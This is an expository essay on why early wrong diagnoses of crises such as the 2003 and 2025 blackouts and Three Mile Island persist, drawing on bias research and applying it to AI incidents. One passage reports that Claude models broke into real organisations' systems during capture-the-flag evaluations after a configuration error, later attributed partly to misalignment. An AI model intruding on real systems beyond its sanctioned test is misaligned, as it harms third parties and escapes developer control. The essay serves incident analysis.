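# How early misdiagnoses of technical crises became locked in, and what that implies for AI incidents

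## What a first diagnosis is and when it counts as locked in

When a complex system such as a power grid, a nuclear reactor or a computer network fails, people usually have to explain the failure before they have gathered all the evidence. Engineers need an explanation to choose a repair, and governments need one to give the public. Some of these early explanations are wrong, and people drop some of those within minutes but defend others for years. Accident investigators, psychologists and, more recently, people who study failures of artificial intelligence (AI) try to explain why.

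On 14 August 2003, shortly after four in the afternoon, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost electricity. Within hours a spokesman for Canada's prime minister announced that lightning had struck a power plant on the American side of the Niagara region, as Cohen reported in *Canada blames outage on fire, lightning* (2003). The prime minister's office then blamed a fire at the plant, while the defence minister, John McCallum, said the fire was at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A spokeswoman for Pennsylvania's emergency agency called this "bizarre". The agency had a direct line to the state's five nuclear plants, and all five were running at full power. The New York governor's office suspected a transmission problem in Canada. In November a joint US-Canadian task force traced the blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio company, according to the archived Canadian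 account *Power Outage*.

A *first diagnosis* is the earliest explanation of a failure that people act on or announce. An operator who shuts a valve because of a mistaken belief about the water level has made one, even if the operator never announces it. Saying that several causes are possible does not count. On the afternoon of 28 April 2025, when a blackout hit Spain and Portugal, the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that the government was not ruling out any hypothesis. Juan Manuel Moreno, president of the region of Andalusia, did make a diagnosis when he said that everything pointed to a cyberattack, as Finch reported in *A blackout of this magnitude can only be caused by a cyberattack* (2025).

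A diagnosis also needs somebody who holds it. Otherwise the explanation may fade, but there is nobody to revise it. Early agency reports blamed the same blackout on a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" and cited the Portuguese grid operator, REN. REN later said the agencies had wrongly attributed the statement to it, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025).

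### Three questions in one explanation

An explanation of a failure can answer three questions: what is happening now, what caused it, and who is responsible. Officials often answer more than one at once. When the Canadian spokesman blamed a lightning strike "on the U.S. side," he was making a claim about cause and hinting at whose problem it was. Moreno's claim of a cyberattack was also about cause, but Finch took it to implicate a foreign power.

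The questions of what is happening, what caused it and who is responsible are answered at different times. People in a control room have to decide what is happening now, often within minutes and from whatever their instruments show, and a wrong answer can lead them to make matters worse. The cause can be established later. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published its final explanation of the Iberian blackout almost eleven months after the event. Its panel of 49 members found many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected in quick succession. Responsibility can remain unsettled even then. ECO News, a Portuguese outlet, headlined its story on the panel's work *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

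*Attribution* means naming who was responsible for a deliberate attack. It is separate from explaining how the attack worked, and an investigator can be right about one and wrong about the other.

### From early error to lock-in

A diagnosis made in the first hours is normally provisional and it is normal for it to be wrong, so some regulators plan for this. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission's draft reporting template for serious AI incidents requires only the likely cause at first and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report.

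A first diagnosis is *locked in* when the people or institution holding it keep it after good evidence against it has reached them. McCallum was wrong about Pennsylvania, but he was repeating a bad tip in the first hours, so his diagnosis was not yet locked in. It would have been if he had repeated the claim a week later, after receiving the plants' operating records.

The test depends on what counts as good evidence. *Contrary evidence* consists of observations that are much likelier if the first diagnosis is false than if it is true. On the evening of the 2003 blackout there were reports of a fire at a Consolidated Edison power plant in New York City, and the mayor, Michael Bloomberg, explained that the smoke came from the plant's automatic shutdown, according to PBS NewsHour's *Electricity Blackout Hits Major U.S., Canadian Cities* (2003). A fire and a shutdown can both produce smoke,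 so the smoke could not separate the two explanations. Five nuclear plants at full power are another matter, because that observation would be very unlikely if a fire at one of them had just brought down the grid. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, puts this exactly:

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(\neg D\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid \neg D)}$$

$D$ stands for the first diagnosis and $E$ for the new observation. Someone who is 80 percent sure of $D$ holds odds of 4 to 1. If $E$ is 20 times likelier when $D$ is false, seeing it changes those odds to 4 to 20, or about 17 percent confidence, so staying at 80 percent would be a mistake. Staying near 80 percent after seeing smoke is reasonable because smoke is about equally likely whether or not $D$ is true.

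In practice nobody knows the ratio exactly, and people who hold a diagnosis may have reason to distrust the source of new evidence. For example, an emergency agency that denies a fire on its own territory has a stake in the answer. An *independent channel* helps to settle such doubts. This is a second source of information that does not share the first one's faults, so two displays wired to one broken sensor are not independent.

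*Revision* is an open change of the explanation by those who hold it, or by a body able to overrule them. Quietly dropping a claim is not a revision, because people who acted on the original statement may never hear of the change. For example, McCallum spoke of an "outage" at the Pennsylvania plant after the minister had spoken of a fire. It is harder to say when evidence has reached a large organisation. Evidence in an engineer's inbox has reached the institution, even if the minister who speaks for it has never seen the message. Evidence that only outsiders have has not reached it, and failing to look for such evidence is a different fault.

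### Three intervals to record

Lock-in is a matter of degree, and it also matters where the delay occurred. The delay can be divided into three intervals. The *time to evidence* runs from the failure to the arrival of contrary evidence, the *time to doubt* from that arrival to the first doubt inside the institution, and the *time to revision* from that doubt to the official change. If the time to evidence is long, the remedy probably lies in instruments or access. A long time to doubt means that people had the evidence but did not read it as contrary. A long time to revision is the most troubling, because the official account stood even though somebody inside knew or suspected it was wrong.

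The cyberattack theory of the Iberian blackout shows how these dates apply, though one of them is missing. The grid failed at 12.33 pm on 28 April 2025. The next day the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ruled out an attack, while Sánchez said that the government had not yet completely done so, according to Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack as the cause* (2025). On 14 May the responsible minister, Sara Aagesen, told parliament that there was no evidence of a cyberattack on the operator, as PV Tech reported in *Spanish Minister rules out cyberattack as reason for April's blackout* (2025). The contrary evidence therefore came one day after the blackout, and the government's statement fifteen days after that. Since the government had never adopted the theory, and Red Eléctrica was judging its own network, the fifteen days look more like checking than lock-in. The first private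 doubt has no public date. This is usual, because people keep their doubts in emails and conversations until an inquiry asks for them.

Existing incident forms do little to show when somebody first had reason to disbelieve the explanation. As Sidhu and colleagues note, the Commission's template distinguishes an incident's start date, end date and date of detection. None of these dates marks that moment.

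### Hindsight bias

Anyone who studies an old failure knows how it ended, and that knowledge distorts their analysis. People who know the outcome of an event overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. More than 800 scholarly papers had featured the bias by 2012, according to Roese and Vohs in *Hindsight bias* (2012). The research goes back to three experiments by Baruch Fischhoff in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003).

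In the basic design, Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible outcomes. He randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four each read an added sentence stating that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of them read a false ending. All the students then divided 100 percent of the probability among the four outcomes based on the passage. Students who read no ending gave a British victory 33.8 percent on average, while those told that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, and in all 24 such comparisons, students who had read an outcome rated it more likely than those who had read no ending. The average rise was 10.8 percentage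 points, and the odds roughly doubled.

The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. The fact that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.78 among students who believed that the British won, 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas won, and 4.28 among those who had read no ending. This is the more worrying result for people who investigate failures, because much of their work is deciding which facts matter. False endings had this effect too. An official who has accepted a wrong cause will probably weigh the known facts to fit it just as readily. But this is a guess, because the students had no reputation at stake and Fischhoff did not test how they would respond when new facts contradicted the ending.

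Fischhoff then tested whether people can ignore an ending they know. Eighty students read one and then had to answer as if they had not. In 13 of 16 cases they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than students who did not know it. The average difference was 9.2 points, not reliably less than the original 10.8. In the last experiment, 94 students had to guess how uninformed students elsewhere had answered. Those who knew an ending credited the others with more foresight in 14 of 16 cases. An investigator who thinks "they should have seen it" may be making the same mistake.

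Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled effect of only 0.12. Pinto's 2024 attempt also failed, but its abstract describes the result in almost the same sentence as the Brazilian paper, so the two failures may rest on one sample. There is also evidence that people can correct themselves. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which participants first judged an outcome in hindsight and gave it a probability of 58.85 percent, then lowered it to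 49.22 percent when asked for a foresight judgement. The bias is probably real, but Fischhoff probably overstated how helpless people are against it.

According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own retrospective on the field, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." For a historical case, reconstructing the perspective means laying out what evidence the person who held the diagnosis had on a given day, including misleading reports, before judging whether the contrary evidence was good.

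### What notorious cases cannot show

Famous misdiagnoses also can't show how often first diagnoses are wrong, even when read carefully, because writers pick them for being wrong. Whether the first diagnosis was wrong in 50 of 1,000 failures or in 500, there would be more than enough cases to fill a book, and the two books would look much the same.

A collection of locked-in misdiagnoses also cannot establish causes on its own. Even if every official who clung to a wrong explanation was working under time pressure, that would prove little without knowing how many officials under the same pressure changed their minds. Cases in which somebody caught the error in time, such as several false missile warnings of the Cold War, provide some of that comparison. They still don't show how often errors are caught, because people remember the dramatic cases.

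Records of AI failures have a similar gap. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has occurred, which leaves out near misses. They also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. If someone corrects a mistaken explanation before any damage follows, the episode may well go unrecorded.

### Terms for the AI cases

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an *AI agent* as an AI that can plan to achieve goals, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent may create files, take actions on websites or hand work to other agents. Its mistakes can therefore be incidents that harm people at an identifiable time, much like mistakes in a control room.

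Developers run *pre-release evaluations* to learn what a model can do, so that they can design suitable safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company, which makes the Claude models, runs these tests without the safeguards that accompany its released products, because it wants to measure the underlying ability. That is safe only if the test environment is sealed off.

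One common test comes from human competitions called *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which participants solve security puzzles for points. PicoCTF, the largest such contest for school and college students, includes taking apart malicious software. An Anthropic employee entered Claude in it on a whim in spring 2025, and Claude went on to beat nearly all its human rivals in basic contests of this kind, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025). In Anthropic's evaluation version, the model is given a fictional scenario and told that a secret, the flag, is on another machine in the network. It has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it finds. The scenarios often include realistic details, so a convincing target isn't necessarily real.

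In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during such exercises, after a configuration error left the test machines connected to the internet. There are two competing kinds of explanation for a case like this. An *operational failure* is harm explained by faulty set-up, procedure or monitoring around a model. *Misalignment* is harm explained by the model's own dispositions differing from what its developers or users intend. Anthropic leaned towards operational failure in its first account, on 30 July, but revised that account within six weeks to include misalignment.

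The evidence for choosing between diagnoses starts with the *transcript*, the full record of a model's inputs, written reasoning, actions and results in one run. The written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, is produced before the model acts. It can look like an admission or an excuse, but it may not reflect what drives the action. Anthropic (2026) called reading it a useful but imperfect tool in the September assessment that revised the first account. Investigators can also use *resampling*, in which they restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often with one detail changed, and see how often it acts the same way. For instance, if a model says it believes its target is simulated, they can add signs that the target is real and check whether the model stops.

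## How a wrong explanation keeps itself alive

People who have to explain a failure, whether of a power grid or an AI model, soon settle on a candidate explanation, which then affects what evidence they look for and how they interpret it. As a result, they can become more confident in a wrong explanation even as evidence against it accumulates.

Suppose a patient's blood oxygen is falling because a plug of mucus in the breathing tube lets too little air reach the lungs. The anaesthetist first thinks of an asthma attack, which also makes the lungs hard to fill, and so focuses on the patient's chest instead of the tube. The anaesthetist looks for signs of asthma and finds some, because a half-blocked tube produces several of the same signs, and then gives a drug to widen the airways. If the oxygen reading rises a little, the anaesthetist credits the drug, and if it doesn't, the anaesthetist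 concludes that the attack is severe. Meanwhile, nobody has tried to pass anything down the breathing tube, which would have revealed the blockage.

Acting on a wrong explanation is the worst part of this loop. Misreading one sign does limited harm if the next sign is clear, but the treatment a doctor chooses also determines which signs the doctor sees next. In the same way, an investigator who suspects a cyberattack will ask for network logs first and may not look at the voltage records for weeks.

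### Evidence that reads both ways

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) reviews the psychological research on such errors. In one experiment, from 1964, Bruner and Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. Everyone saw the same final image, but fewer than a quarter of those who started with a badly blurred picture ever recognised it, compared with more than half of those who started with a slightly blurred one. Guesses made from poor evidence apparently made it harder for people to interpret the better evidence that followed.

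Rabin and Schrag point out that this might be mere inattention. People who feel sure may stop looking, which saves effort and need not be irrational. *Confirmatory bias*, the tendency to misread ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes, is a stronger claim. The best support for it in their review is a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross, who asked 70 students to judge a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Students who had only seen her playing in a well-off neighbourhood put her at 4.29 school grades on average, and those who had only seen her in a poor one put her at 3.90. The other half of each group also watched the same video of her answering questions with mixed success, and their averages were 4.67 and 3.71. The video widened the gap from 0.39 of a grade to 0.96.

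The experimenters chose which first impression each student got, which matters because people who choose their own side may also differ in how they weigh evidence of any kind. A study by Plous has this limitation. It gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power identical material about the Three Mile Island reactor accident and a false missile alert. Afterwards, 54 percent of the supporters were more favourable to nuclear power and 7 percent were less favourable, while 45 percent of the opponents were more hostile and 7 percent were less hostile.

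It is often sensible to interpret an unclear sign using what one already believes. A teacher who knows that a student is good may fairly give a muddled answer a good mark. Rabin and Schrag explain that the mistake is to then treat that mark as further evidence that the student is good. The anaesthetist makes the same mistake by deciding that stiff lungs mean asthma, and then becoming surer of asthma because the lungs are stiff. If stiff lungs are equally likely with asthma and with a blocked tube, they should not change the odds between the two.

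### The Rabin-Schrag model

Rabin and Schrag then asked how much damage such misreading can do if evidence never stops arriving. In their model, a person considers two explanations that seem equally likely at first, only one of which is true. The person receives independent signals, each of which favours the truth with probability $t > 1/2$. While undecided, the person reads signals correctly. Once one explanation seems more likely, the person still reads signals that agree with it correctly, but mistakes each disagreeing signal for an agreeing one with probability $q$. The person is unaware of these mistakes and correctly applies Bayes' rule to the signals as they seemed.

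Suppose the person currently favours the wrong explanation. A new signal can seem to support it because the signal really is misleading, with probability $1-t$, or because it is correct and the person misreads it, with probability $tq$. Altogether:

$$P(\text{signal seems to support the wrong explanation}) = (1-t)+tq$$

If this is more than one half, the evidence on average moves the person further from the truth. Rearranging gives the condition

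$$q > 1-\frac{1}{2t}$$

For $t = 0.7$ the threshold is about 0.286. With $q = 0.4$, the probability above is $0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58$. On average, 70 out of 100 signals count against the wrong explanation, but the person notices only 42 of them.

To find the chance of permanent error, think of a running tally. The wrong explanation is one signal ahead, and the tally has to fall back to level before the person can start afresh. A tally that rises with probability 0.58 and falls with probability 0.42 gets back to level with probability $0.42/0.58$, or 0.724. If the right explanation is ahead, a signal seems to support it with probability $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.82$, and the chance of falling back to level is $0.18/0.82$, or 0.220. Let $W$ be the probability that an undecided person ends up permanently wrong. The first signal misleads with probability 0.3, so

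$$W = 0.3\,(0.276 + 0.724\,W) + 0.7\,(0.220\,W)$$

which gives $W \approx 0.13$. About 13 percent of such people become certain of the wrong explanation, however much evidence they receive.

The risk depends heavily on the order of the evidence. It is $0.276 + 0.724 \times 0.132$, or about 37 percent, if the first signal misleads, compared with $0.220 \times 0.132$, or about 3 percent, if the first signal is correct. If the first two signals both seem to support the wrong explanation, the risk is 54 percent.

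The quality of the evidence matters too. Rabin and Schrag's formula gives these results for a person who misreads 40 percent of disagreeing signals:

| Probability that a signal is correct ($t$) | Misreading needed for permanent error ($q$ above) | Chance of permanent error at $q = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0% |

Below the threshold, people always abandon a wrong belief eventually, but it may take a while. With $t = 0.7$ and $q = 0.2$, someone who has just adopted the wrong explanation needs about eight signals on average to become undecided again, while an unbiased reader needs two or three. In an operating theatre, waiting for eight signals could mean correcting the mistake too late.

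Each correct signal in the worked example is weak evidence by itself, only 2.3 times more likely if the accepted explanation is false than if it is true. Four of them together are about 30 times more likely. An institution can therefore have good contrary evidence without recognising it, because people explained away each piece separately. This would show up as a long time to doubt, and afterwards everyone could honestly say they never saw decisive evidence.

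Rabin and Schrag also show that people with this bias are on average too sure of what they currently believe. People who have just changed their minds are an exception. They had been misreading evidence that supported their new view, so they are probably less sure of it than they should be.

Rabin and Schrag acknowledge that their model is simple. It keeps the rate of misreading the same however strongly a person believes, though the rate might be expected to rise with the strength of the belief. People also differ. In an experiment on financial advice by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, almost two thirds of participants chose in line with a theory in which people use unclear signals to reinforce what they already believe, but more than a third did not. The arithmetic doesn't require a human reader, so the question of misread evidence comes up again with the AI models in the 2026 intrusions.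 The model's biggest omission is action. Its signals keep arriving whatever the person does, whereas the anaesthetist learns nothing about the tube without testing it.

### Trainee anaesthetists and a blocked tube

The blocked breathing tube comes from a study by Jenny Rudolph, which Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, used to build a model of their own. The 39 participants were advanced trainees in anaesthesia, and each took over a simulated emergency in a fully staffed operating theatre with a computer-controlled mannequin. The patient was a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Several diagnoses were plausible, but there was evidence against all of them except the mucus plug. Rudolph recorded what the doctors said about their diagnoses, tests and treatments, and went through the videos with them afterwards. She then sorted them into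 four groups:

| | Stalled | Fixated | Wandering | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Solved the breathing problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Different diagnoses considered (average) | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favourite (average) | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis (average) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

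The fixated doctors resemble officials with a locked-in diagnosis. They thought of other explanations, nearly four each, but kept returning to their favourite. They repeated the same treatment instead of taking the next step of the standard procedure, which might have ruled that explanation out. The adaptive doctors worked through the steps, which gave them evidence against their own ideas.

More doctors failed by drifting between diagnoses than by fixating on one. They moved from one plausible diagnosis to the next and hardly tested any of them, so they had little basis for choosing. Morrison and colleagues warn that trying to cure fixation by telling people to keep an open mind may make this drifting more common.

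A computer simulation by Morrison and colleagues suggests why sticking with a wrong diagnosis and dropping a right one too early are related. A simulated doctor starts with a diagnosis, takes steps that gradually produce evidence, and gives less weight to new evidence the more plausible the current diagnosis seems. Meanwhile, an alternative becomes more plausible and replaces the current diagnosis if it overtakes it. Morrison and colleagues made the first three diagnoses wrong and the fourth right, then changed only how strongly belief reduced the weight of evidence. When the effect was strong, the doctor never left the first diagnosis. When it was weak, the doctor reached the correct diagnosis but dropped it before the evidence for it had come in. With a moderate effect, the doctor settled on the correct diagnosis. Faster testing also helped some of the doctors who had switched too early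 to do so.

These findings rest on one scenario and 39 trainees. Rudolph sorted the trainees into four groups using the same recordings that showed who succeeded, so the table is better as a description than as a test. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of their model could produce the same behaviour. For example, a doctor who is slow to think of alternatives will look fixated without misreading anything. In the dissertation on the study, *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph concluded that the failures came more from limits in reflection and communication than from weak technical knowledge. That would fit the fixated group, who knew the procedures but did not finish them.

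### A diagnosis already on the form

Rudolph's doctors came up with their own diagnoses, but people often inherit one from whoever was there before them. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examines this in the emergency departments of the US veterans' health system. *Anchoring bias* means relying on one piece of information, often the earliest, and adjusting too little to what comes later. The study covered 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a clot in the lungs, which is dangerous and needs different tests.

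Before a physician saw the patient, a nurse entered a reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1 percent of visits. Every patient in the study already had that diagnosis, so the entry added little to what a physician could find in the records. Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same physician, adjusting for age, medical history and other differences. Physicians tested for a clot, the rival explanation, in 8.8 percent of visits with the mention and 13.4 percent of those without it. When they did test, they did so 15.5 minutes later on average if heart failure was mentioned. They ordered the blood test for worsening heart failure in 78.0 percent of visits with the mention and 71.1 percent of those without it.

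During the emergency visit, physicians found a clot in 0.08 percent of the labelled patients and 0.23 percent of the others. Within 30 days, clots had been found in 1.2 percent of the labelled patients and 1.1 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ly and colleagues infer that clots were about as common in both groups and that the label delayed their discovery.

The evidence that physicians tested labelled patients less is stronger than the evidence that the label was the cause. JournalFeed, a site that reviews medical papers, notes that nurses probably did not write the label at random. Of the labelled patients, 43.6 percent had earlier admissions for worsening heart failure, against 25.5 percent of the others. Ly and colleagues adjusted for such admissions, but patients may also have told both the nurse and the physician that their heart failure was worsening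 again. The 30-day figures are also imprecise, compatible with anything from a fifth fewer clots among labelled patients to a third more, and they include only clots that somebody eventually found. After criticism from Aberegg and Graham, Ly and Song (2023) agreed in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* that earlier anchoring research had used numbers as anchors and that controlled experiments would be useful.

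One practical suggestion for medicine is to give physicians the symptoms instead of a diagnosis. Other fields could do the same with little effort. An engineer who reads "pressure falling, cause unknown" in a handover note has more reason to investigate than one who reads "leaking valve".

### Taking back a cause

People can go on using a wrong explanation even after someone has found and announced the error. In the usual experiment, participants read a series of reports about a fictional warehouse fire. One report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one says that the liquids did not cause the fire. When participants then answer questions about the event, many of their answers still rely on the liquids explanation. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. Connor Desai (2018), in *(Dis) continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, notes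 that it can last even after an unambiguous correction.

Psychologists once thought people kept relying on discredited information because they draw conclusions from a report as they read and, after a correction, fail to find and change all of them. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert question this view in *Memory and Discredited Information*. If it were right, an immediate correction should work better than a late one, because people would have had less time to draw conclusions. When Johnson and Seifert tested this in 1994, participants who read the correction immediately relied on the discredited information as much as those who read it later. Participants relied on it less when they were given another cause to replace it.

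An earlier paper by Johnson and Seifert helps to explain this. Participants reused discredited information if it had supplied a cause for the events, but not if the story had mentioned it only in passing. Removing the cause leaves the events unexplained, and the old cause would still explain them.

When Red Eléctrica ruled out a cyberattack the day after the Iberian blackout, nobody could yet say what had caused the outage. Johnson and Seifert's findings suggest that such a denial will persuade fewer people than it should, and that issuing it sooner or more forcefully may not help much. Naming another cause would help, but an organisation that hurries to name one may replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

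The participants may not have been entirely unreasonable. Someone who reads one report and then a bare denial has to decide which to believe, and official denials are sometimes false. Still, the finding suggests that lock-in can continue after an institution revises its official explanation, because staff who have read the revision may go on reasoning from the old one.

### Laboratories and institutions

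Most of this research is about individuals who had little or nothing at stake and spent perhaps an hour on a case they would never see again. Ly and colleagues studied working physicians, but one decision at a time. Even for individuals, such biases are difficult to measure outside the laboratory, as Andrews, Logan and Sinkey say in *Identifying Confirmatory Bias in the Field*, which studies the experts who rank American college football teams each week. *First Impression Bias* (2020) describes a similar bias among professional financial analysts, who seem to give more weight to their earliest and latest experiences than to those in between. Neither study is about an organisation defending its account of a failure.

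An organisation could interpret evidence more accurately than its members do individually if it divided the evidence among them. Rabin and Schrag imagine an employer with 1,000 signals to interpret. One biased person who reads all of them may extract far less information than 1,000 people who read one each, because none of the 1,000 has been influenced by earlier signals. In their example, the single reader is wrong about 13 percent of the time, while a majority vote of the 1,000 would almost never be wrong.

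But the vote works only if nobody has told the 1,000 what to think. Suppose the director announces the wrong explanation and they all believe it. Each of them then has a 0.58 probability of seeing support for it, and the majority will almost certainly confirm the director's mistake. Their judgments would look independent but share the same source of error. Real staff are less uniform than this, and some will distrust the director, but a large team is no protection by itself.

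An organisation could also do worse because of self-interest. An official may understand the contrary evidence but keep quiet because a revision would invite lawsuits or lead to somebody losing their job, a choice that students judging a fictional fire don't face. An experiment can therefore show that honest people hold on to a wrong explanation even without such motives, but one needs the documents to tell how much of a real case came from honest misreading and how much from self-interest.

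### The case for committing early

Some researchers would object that people who work in emergencies need to commit early to an explanation. *Beyond Decisionmaking* (Flach, 2016) recounts that when the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed firefighters, they denied making decisions and said that they put out fires. The fire commanders Klein studied typically considered one explanation at a time, checked in their heads whether it fitted, and acted on it. For experienced commanders facing a building that might collapse, that is probably better than listing alternatives.

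Rudolph's results partly support the objection. The wandering doctors failed because they did not commit to anything long enough to learn from it. Morrison and colleagues conclude that some self-reinforcing confidence is necessary when a person has to act to get evidence. The Rabin-Schrag model is also somewhat reassuring. With $t = 0.7$ and $q = 0.4$, someone who kept observing signals would end up right about 87 percent of the time despite misreading some of them, compared with 70 percent for someone who stopped after one signal.

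Bias can also be hard to identify from outside. Sabourian and Sibert (2008) describe three situations in which rational behaviour has the same observable results as confirmation bias. For example, a doctor who ignores a faint sign because checking it would take too long looks the same as one who is fooling themselves. Persistence in a wrong explanation therefore doesn't prove bias. To judge whether someone was biased, one has to know how informative the evidence was at the time and how much time or effort checking it would have taken.

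The objection is strongest while the emergency lasts and acting is the only way to learn more. It is much weaker for a ministry that has months to explain a blackout and can have somebody else test the rival explanation. Even in the operating theatre, the doctors who succeeded committed to a diagnosis and then worked through the steps that could prove it wrong.

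## Three Mile Island and two blackouts: wrong explanations in control rooms

Unlike an anaesthetist, who can touch the patient, the people who run a reactor or a power grid work from lights, gauges, alarms and telephone calls, and they seldom see the valve or the power line itself. A broken instrument can mislead them, and so can a working one if they misunderstand what it measures.

### A light and a water gauge

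Three Mile Island is a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its reactors heated water that circulated through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve on top opened if the pressure rose too far.

At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor could no longer get rid of its heat properly, so the pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down, although radioactive material in the core kept producing about 6 percent of the earlier heat. Five seconds later, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping through it.

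The operators' first diagnosis was that the valve had closed, because a light on the control panel showed that its electric power had gone off. The light depended on that power, so it would have looked the same with the valve open.

The operators also believed that the reactor had plenty of water. Two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute. The water level in the pressurizer kept rising, and the operators had learned in training not to let the system fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the operators, switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

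The gauge was working, but the pressure had fallen so low that water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water from the reactor up into the pressurizer. The level there rose while the reactor was emptying. A high level had always meant plenty of water before, and nothing on the gauge showed that this was no longer true. The operators even began to drain water off. In the first 100 minutes the system lost some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity.

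The operators kept receiving evidence against their explanation, but they responded to each symptom without revising it. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, a clear sign of a leak. Frederick then learned that the sump held more than six feet of water. He did not know where it had come from and sensibly recommended switching off the sump pumps to avoid moving possibly radioactive water out of the building. Shortly after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. Fearing damage to the pumps, the operators had switched off all four by 5:41, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

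The most useful reading was the temperature of the pipe between the relief valve and its drain tank. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, but a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the crew were used to readings of about 198. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered a reading of around 230 that morning and attributed it to the steam that had passed through when the valve first opened. This was reasonable for the first few minutes, but a pipe behind a closed valve cools down, and the recorded temperature reached 285. Tracking the temperature over time, instead of judging it once, would have shown whether the heat was left over from the first opening or the valve was still open.

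The crew's mistakes are understandable. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operator Craig Faust later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. They had never seen this combination of events in the plant or the training simulator.

### The question from outside

George Kunder, the reactor's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and saw that the pressurizer level was off the top of the scale while the pressure was low, which he had never known to happen. Even so, the valve stayed open for more than another hour and a half.

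Shortly after 6:00 Kunder joined a conference call with two managers and Leland Rogers, the local representative of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier. Rogers later testified that he had asked whether the block valve, a backup valve on the same line, was shut. Kunder did not know, sent someone to find out, and soon reported that it was shut. The crew closed the block valve at 6:22, which stopped the leak after 2 hours and 22 minutes.

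It is unclear who deserves credit for closing the valve. Frederick testified that a shift supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, but also that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. If Rogers or the incoming supervisor prompted it, then a *fresh observer* ended the leak, meaning someone who joins late and had no part in the first diagnosis. Unlike the crew, that person had not spent two hours finding reasons for the hot pipe. If the crew had simply run out of ideas, a fresh observer played no part.

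Kunder's case also counts against relying on fresh eyes alone. He was new to the scene and found the readings strange, but that was not enough. Rogers, by contrast, asked about one particular valve, which somebody could check almost at once.

The valve stuck at about 4:01 and the sump alarm sounded at 4:11, so the time to evidence was ten minutes at most. If doubt about the valve began with Rogers's question, the time to doubt was nearly two hours and the time to revision was about twenty minutes.

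The belief about the water lasted longer. The crew did not turn the injection pumps up again until about 7:20, almost an hour after closing the valve, and then ran them at the higher rate for only 18 minutes. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water. Once the crew had closed the valve, they should have realized where the water in the sump had come from, and so how much the reactor might have lost, and it remains unexplained why they waited.

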